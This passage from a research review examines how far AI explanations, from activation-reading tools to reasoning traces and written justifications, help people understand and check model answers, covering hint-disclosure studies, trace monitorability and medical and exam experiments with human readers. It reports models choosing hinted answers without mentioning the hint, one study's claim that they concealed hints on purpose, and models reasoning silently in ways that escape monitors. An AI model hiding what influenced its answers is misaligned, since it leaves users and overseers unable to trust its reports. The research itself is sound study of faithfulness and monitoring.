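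Longer training didn't always help either. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for secret words kept rising for most of training, and the score for hints stayed flat. The score for historical period fell even as the NLAs became better at rebuilding activations. So did the score for whether a description named a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without showing its working.

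Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful information with information that better helps to reconstruct activations. For example, repeating the source text could help to rebuild an activation but wouldn't help an auditor understand how the model solved a problem. The flat score for hints may have a different cause. Bazzani and Mossing cite CHIVE as a sign that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with another prompt. If so, a better NLA would not reveal more.

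### Learning to predict without reading activations

A model can also learn to predict the effects of edits from examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. On new claims, it scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

The training seems to have taught Qwen general facts about how it behaves, rather than how to consult its own internal state. The researchers also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same kind of claims about Qwen, and trained Qwen on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

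### AI readers and human readers

AI models did all the reading in these tests, so the results don't measure how much the tools help people. Claude, GPT and Gemini models made the predictions for CHIVE, Claude Sonnet ran the audits, and Qwen and Opus read the descriptions for Bazzani and Mossing. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-14B in place of people to test whether sparse autoencoder features help a reader decide if a model was trained on toxic comments. Showing five features raised accuracy by about four percentage points, but showing one had no effect.

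The effects may not carry over to people, since they differ even between AI readers. The NLA lowered Gemini's score much more than Opus's. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled stronger ones. People might benefit more than Opus did if they find a long piece of code hard to follow unaided. But they might benefit less because a predictor could request up to 160 NLA descriptions for a single claim, far more than most people would read.

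## Written reasoning as an explanation

The explanation most chatbot users see is text in which the model gives reasons for its answer. They never see a feature label or an NLA description. How much readers can learn from this text depends partly on when the model wrote it and who has edited it since.

### Traces, summaries and explanations after the answer

A language model writes its reasoning trace before its answer. It writes one token at a time and takes everything it has written so far as input, so the trace can affect the answer. For example, a model working out the cost of a trip can write "£14 each" in its trace and use that figure ten lines later.

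An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer. Claude gave this kind of explanation when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Such an explanation may still be accurate, or it may just describe how people usually solve the problem.

Companies often show users a summary of the trace, or nothing at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what several companies offered in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries and the hidden trace's token count. Anthropic could return the full trace or a summary written by a model, but some of its models left both out by default. Google let developers view the model's thinking in one of its consoles. A summary can lose information twice, because the trace may omit something that influenced the answer and the summary may omit something in the trace.

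### Planting a hint

To test whether traces omit important influences, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, and one way to know is to add an influence themselves. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers, say, C. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint changed its answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They exclude questions where the model did not switch to the hinted option.

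disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted option where the trace mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Suppose 100 hints cause a model to switch its answer 40 times, and its written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 25%. In the other 30 cases, a reader would see an argument for the hinted answer but no mention of the hint.

Anthropic used this test in 2025 on two models that are now old. The disclosure rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The six kinds of hint included some that seemed friendly, such as a user's own guess at the answer, and others that were messages saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in the same study, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer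 than those that mentioned it. Young also reports that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and more explicit versions of the hints. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

| What the model was told | Disclosure rate |
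|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be included. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more open.

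DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. The scoring method certainly affects the rate. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when Claude judged whether each trace relied on the hint. It was 97.3% under a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as disclosure. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the hinted answer on other grounds would count as disclosure under the search, but might not under Claude's judgement.

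A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing information, but final answers are much shorter than traces and leave out most of what the traces contain.

These tests may even overestimate how much traces reveal about ordinary influences, because their hints always point to a wrong answer. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

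### Ignoring a hint and hiding it

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave hints to 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 9,154 trials. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out.

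The 20.7% figure includes trials where the model ignored the hint, so it measures disclosure differently from the earlier studies. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, with a tag marking "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. It correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product". It didn't mention the tag, but it had no reason to, because the tag played no part in its answer.

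A more relevant estimate excludes the trials in which the instructions told models to report hints, since every response in those trials mentioned one. In the other 3,819 trials of Mehta's main experiment, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 382 times, or about 10% of the time. Even this figure may overstate the hints' influence, because some of the 382 answers may have been ordinary mistakes. Mehta did not check for this by first asking the same questions without hints.

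Answers to the follow-up question are also weak evidence of concealment. The original question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint when asked, even if it had not used the hint before. Asking about hints can prompt false reports. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported a hint in 68.2% of trials.

In a separate comparison, that instruction also lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned hints.

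### When a model needs its written steps

In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged correct hints in the form of equations more than 80% of the time, but often used simpler hints without saying so. A model has to work through an equation to use it, but it can copy an answer attributed to a professor without any reasoning, so leaving that hint out of its written reasoning doesn't make the task harder.

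This suggests that traces are most trustworthy when the model needs them to reach its answer. Each token passes through the model's layers only once, which limits how much the model can work out before it writes something down. On a long calculation, it may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. Leaving those out would make the answer worse, whereas leaving out the professor would not.

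Traces also come with the answer and require no separate tool. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, argues that reading traces for signs of intended misbehaviour is imperfect but promising. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors did better when they read traces than when they saw only a model's actions, and that longer traces were usually more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models did.

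A monitor can benefit from an incomplete reasoning trace, because one sentence about a plan to cheat is enough to raise an alarm. Someone who wants to know why a model chose an answer needs a more complete trace, because an incomplete one may omit the influence that mattered.

Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing any steps, and this ability improves with better pretraining, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute describes the trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in tests GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved only problems that would take at most six minutes.

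### Which steps changed the outcome

A reasoning trace can mention everything relevant and still mislead readers about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in small language models' traces affected the answer. They kept the trace up to a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the next step included.

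importance of a step = (share of reruns reaching the original answer with the step) − (share without it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for an error, and the sentences that introduced the two checks looked equally important. The first check, of the problem's set-up, made no difference. The second, of the coordinates of point A, found a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

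The researchers counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the share by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps qualified. They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text alone. The best model without training for this task scored far below the achievable maximum, so they trained models on thousands of examples and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained model rated most important.

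| Final answer | Consequential steps among the reader's top picks | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

The maximum is below 100% because 50 reruns give only an estimate of each step's importance. The readers did well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot. On correct answers, they could rarely find the step where the model had made progress. All the readers were language models, so people might do better or worse.

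A step can score zero and still be necessary. If a model can reliably evaluate a logical expression, it will reach the right answer from almost any point, so no single step will change the share of correct answers much. Du and colleagues also report that turning on the smallest model's extended reasoning raised the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onward from 24% to 61%. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. However, each rerun includes new reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably reaches the answer. It may still need to write down the steps to get there.

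Using the same method, the researchers gave a model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained a consequential step. A trace could therefore mention the hint, and so pass the usual planted-hint test, even though none of the reasoning around it affected the answer.

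### What readers find easy to follow

The written reasoning that helps models most may be hard for people to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained small models on different kinds of written reasoning and asked 100 people to rate each kind. The models answered questions about time, such as which events in a passage overlapped.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the details of the study. Each participant saw five questions with answers and one kind of reasoning, and rated the reasoning on a five-point scale. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations, and an algorithm built the fourth kind of text from the relevant facts in the passage.

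| What participants read | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Text built by the algorithm | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on the full traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, while training on the algorithm's text was among the least effective methods. The 2026 paper also found that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and that incorrect traces did not always make the answers worse.

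The questions needed only one or two facts from the passage, so readers may have found a long trace tiresome when they wouldn't on a hard maths problem. The ratings also can't show whether readers understood the model. The algorithm's text scored highest, at 4.86, for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, even though it wasn't a record of a model's reasoning.

### Reasoning that leads others to the same answer

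A good explanation should lead someone else to the same conclusion. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this with five models and 100 medical calculations based on patients' notes. They took one model's written reasoning, had another model remove any statement of the answer, and gave the result to the other models in place of their own reasoning. This raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%.

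Some of this was agreement on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model, Nemotron. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning raised Nemotron's score from 14% to 26%. Further training can make reasoning more persuasive without making it more accurate. After one small DeepSeek model was trained on these calculations with reinforcement learning, its reasoning made other models agree with each other much more often (39%, up from 11%), but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

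Pal and colleagues then asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces produced in four ways. The researchers preferred the kinds of trace that led models to agree, and agreement predicted their ratings better than accuracy did. They gave the highest ratings to traces from a method in which two models proposed each next piece of text and a third chose the one it scored as most predictable. With only four kinds of trace, one unusual kind could account for much of the pattern. The participants rated the reasoning but did not use it to judge an answer, because many lacked the medical expertise.

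## Do explanations help readers catch a wrong answer?

A reader can find an explanation clear and convincing and still accept a wrong answer. To test whether explanations help readers catch wrong answers, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers with different kinds of explanation.

### Exam problems that readers can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report the most direct test of reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each, in maths, physics and chemistry, from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, which was right on four of the eight. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they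 judged correctly.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that gave reasons for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after seeing the answer.

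To separate discrimination from a general willingness to accept answers, psychologists often use a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the model behind d′, each answer gives the reader some impression of how likely it is to be right, and the reader accepts answers above a threshold. A reader who lowers the threshold accepts more correct answers and more wrong ones, but d′ stays the same. It rises only if the impressions given by correct and wrong answers differ more. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of 1, a reader with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers would judge 69% of them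 correctly.

Palod and colleagues don't report d′, but we can calculate it from their acceptance rates. For the people who saw traces, it is z(75%) − z(54%) = 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
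| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted about 7 points more of the correct answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. These two groups were about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, while people who saw only the answer did little better than chance.

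This fits poorly with the paper's abstract, in which Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that only two-sided explanations helped readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. Traces persuaded readers mainly when the answer was correct. The description fits one-sided explanations slightly better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14.

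The paper's main measure, "false trust", doesn't support the abstract either. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%), compared with 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. The researchers nevertheless write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer.

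### What the significance tests support

The differences are uncertain because each group had only about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the gain in d′ from traces would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. It may be wider because each person made eight judgements. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish that traces helped, and it doesn't firmly establish that two-sided explanations did either.

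The paper's regression tests compare the two-sided group with each of the other groups, but don't compare traces with the answer alone. The two-sided group judged answers significantly more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Its accuracy was almost identical to that of people who saw traces (p = 0.93), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong answers they accepted (p = 0.14).

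Even the result in favour of two-sided explanations is fragile. The two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, but the paper's interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero. The regression puts the odds of a correct judgement with only the answer at 53–97% of the odds with a two-sided explanation, but this interval is narrower than about 200 judgements per group would normally give. The raw counts give roughly 50–111%, which includes equal odds.

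Which explanation is more useful also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people kept accepting correct and wrong answers at the rates in the table. If 90 of 100 answers were correct, people would judge 72 correctly with traces and 66 with two-sided explanations. If only 10 were correct, they would judge 49 correctly with traces and 55 with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would therefore be better for an unreliable model, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

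### When readers can work out the answer themselves

Palod and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they knew each problem before seeing the answer. When participants said they couldn't solve it, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly if they saw only the answer, 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with a two-sided explanation. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they did best with the answer alone, judging 80.0% correctly, compared with 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. People rarely said this, so these last figures are based on few judgements, but they suggest that an explanation can make readers who don't need it less accurate.

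A much larger experiment had similar results. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people attempted ten logical reasoning problems that needed no specialist knowledge, like those in the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They had to consult an AI chatbot on each problem but gave their own answers. Some saw only the chatbot's answer, some saw its full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer, and others saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning. The researchers chose the problems so that the chatbots answered five of the ten correctly.

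| Average per participant | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participant's own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Confidence score | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The confidence score is the chance that a participant felt surer of a random correct answer than of a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were low in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. Everyone overestimated their results, and people who saw full traces overestimated the most.

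People who copied the chatbot every time would have solved five problems. Those who saw only its answers solved about six, while those who saw its full reasoning traces lost more than half of that advantage. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 35% of the full-trace group said they relied on it as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group said they had reached their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Reading the trace may therefore have replaced thinking that people would otherwise have done themselves.

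However, the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other groups saw output from GPT-5, which doesn't show its full traces. The two models solved the same number of problems, but their answers may have differed in other ways, such as how convincing their mistakes were. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Comparing summaries with answers alone is cleaner because both came from GPT-5. Summaries made no significant difference to how many problems people solved, but they increased people's trust in the AI.

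Fernandes and colleagues also examined why people overestimated their scores. Both kinds of reasoning made the chatbot seem more interesting and enjoyable to use, and people who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate themselves more. Trust did not predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. The link between enjoyment and overestimation is a correlation. People rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

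### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

A model usually has some information about how likely its answer is to be right. When it answers a multiple-choice question, for example, it gives each option a probability, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

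In the first experiment, people read the models' default explanations. The researchers scored people's confidence and the models' own confidence using the measure in the last row of the table above. The models scored 0.75–0.78 and people scored 0.59–0.60. So the models' probabilities contained much information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

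The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how much doubt it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single statement, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

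The wording mattered more. People were much less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was "not sure" than when it wrote that it was "sure". In this experiment, the researchers had told the models how much doubt to express, regardless of their actual confidence, so the wording often misled readers. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people were significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment.

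Recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make people's own answers more accurate. For readers without specialist knowledge, wording that expresses doubt may be useful mainly as a reason to check another source.

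### Two-sided explanations and web search

Looking elsewhere takes time, and an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), measured the trade-off. It asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check, such as one about Neptune's moons and the spacecraft that have visited the planet. Half of the claims were true. Some participants saw only the claim, some also read ten passages that a search tool had found on Wikipedia, and some read a one-sided explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

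| What participants saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT judged correctly | Claims ChatGPT judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly. Overall, the explanation helped people as much as the passages did, and reading it took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Across all claims, people who read the explanation also did slightly worse than if they had copied ChatGPT's verdict every time, which would have made them right on 78% of claims.

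Another group read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Reading both significantly reduced people's reliance on ChatGPT when it was wrong, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages. Adding a one-sided explanation to the passages was no better than showing the passages alone. Si and colleagues therefore recommend reading the passages when mistakes could have serious consequences.

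The two-sided explanations also left out ChatGPT's verdict. People may have relied on ChatGPT less because they didn't know which side it favoured, rather than because they had read the opposing case. In the study of exam problems, every group saw the AI's answer, so a hidden verdict can't explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers there.

Examples from both studies suggest how a two-sided explanation might help. The claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was true. When ChatGPT argued that it was false, it wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim. In the exam study, R1 solved one integral correctly, and DeepSeek-V3's case against the answer mostly listed mistakes that somebody might make, without identifying any that R1 had made. A reader who can't solve the problem may still notice that one side's argument is weak. If so, the method will work less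 well with models that can argue convincingly for a false conclusion.

### The formats people prefer

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how well it helps them find errors. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for one-sided explanations that another model had written afterwards (83%) and least often for R1's actual traces (56.5%). When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. But they gave this rating after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

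Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared preferences with error detection more directly. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted one mistake into some of the solutions. In the error-detection task, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, and looked for the mistaken step, if there was one. Afterwards, the participants chose their favourite format.

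| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Inserted mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step text backed by a vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

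More people chose the plan format than any other, but readers located only 57% of the mistakes in plans, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step text. A plan separates the approach from the calculations, which may make a solution look orderly without making a wrong step easier to spot.

The mismatch is smaller than Lim and colleagues suggest. The plan beat plain text by 13 votes to 11, and when the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain text got the most votes, 16 of 50. The series of smaller problems got the most votes for showing where an error was, and people did locate 90.5% of the mistakes in it. It also had the highest false-alarm rate, but each format had at most 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty solutions. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could mean 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

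Seeing the same problem six times may also have made mistakes easier to find, since a participant could compare a faulty solution with a correct one seen earlier. Participants also had to find a faulty step in a written solution, which is different from judging a final answer. The studies of written reasoning found that a model can write faulty reasoning and still reach the right answer.

### How much an explanation could add

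Explanations can fail to help because people ignore what is in them, because they contain nothing that people didn't already know, or because there was little to gain in the first place. The framework by Guo and colleagues, which includes the proof that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation, also gives researchers a way to tell these cases apart. It defines three quantities:

theoretic value = best possible score using the details of each case − best possible score without them

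human-complementary value = best possible score using the details − best possible score using only people's unaided decisions

behavioural value = people's score with the explanation − people's score without it

Suppose, as an invented example, that people have to pick out fake hotel reviews, and half of the reviews are fake. Someone could score 50% without reading the reviews by always guessing "fake". If an ideal reader would score 90%, the theoretic value is the difference, 40 points. If people score 60% without help, and nobody could beat that score using only their decisions, the human-complementary value is 30 points. An explanation that raises people's score to 70% has a behavioural value of 10 points, a third of the human-complementary value.

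Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so an explanation could still improve them a lot. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points, depending on the type of explanation and review. The largest fall came when people judged beer reviews with explanations for both possible answers, so explaining both sides does not always help. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted these results. They recommend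 first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that contain what people miss.

That test would miss some useful explanations, because an explanation can also help by pointing people to something they had overlooked in the review itself. A higher score also doesn't show that the explanation's content helped. In the experiment on deceptive reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, and the interval for this gain (3 to 10 points) overlaps the interval for real highlights (7 to 13). Random highlights may have made people read more carefully. They may also have made people follow the AI more often, which would raise accuracy if the AI was better at the task than they were, even if they were no better at noticing its mistakes. An experiment can separate these effects from the effect of the content only if it includes a group that sees a meaningless explanation,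 and none of the experiments with language models described here had one.

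## Medical experiments: expertise, format and timing

An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, but someone who knows little about the subject can judge it only by how plausible it sounds. Researchers can use medical cases to test how much this difference matters, because the correct diagnoses are known and people with different amounts of training can attempt the same cases.

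### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI, which was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

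On average, the AI raised people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each format.

| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that more people agreed with it. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right (by 4.8 points) and when it was wrong (by 6.5 points). There was no sign that they helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They had the highest average gain only because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the prediction alone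 would work better once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but the extra loss of accuracy from written explanations when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

A separate image classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V wrote a justification for each, so the justifications did not record how the classifier reached its answers. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign but also occurs in harmless moles. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs but often relied on ambiguous ones. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

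### Physicians with harder cases

Xu and colleagues also had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin diseases from photographs. This task was much harder because the physicians had to type their own diagnoses, up to three per case. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right in about four of five cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that in the published version, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

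When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice, but the physicians started from an average accuracy of 11.5%, so they could hardly have lost 21 points as the lay people did. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no loss. The physicians didn't follow good advice very closely. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the AI's own accuracy, although the right answer was among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases.

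A fairer test of expertise compares people on the same task. Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students and found that significantly more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got no case right when the AI was wrong. But this measure does not separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. Someone who ignored the AI and diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The students may have known less than the physicians. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's output.

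Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Specialists should be better able to check explanations in their own field. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

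In one case, a woman had an inflamed eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step explanation connected these facts and concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread. A radiologist could check each fact against the case description. The list put a different kind of cancer first and didn't include melanoma.

The table shows the radiologists' gain over the group without AI and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The match rates are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported them separately for correct and incorrect explanations.

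| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain in points | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
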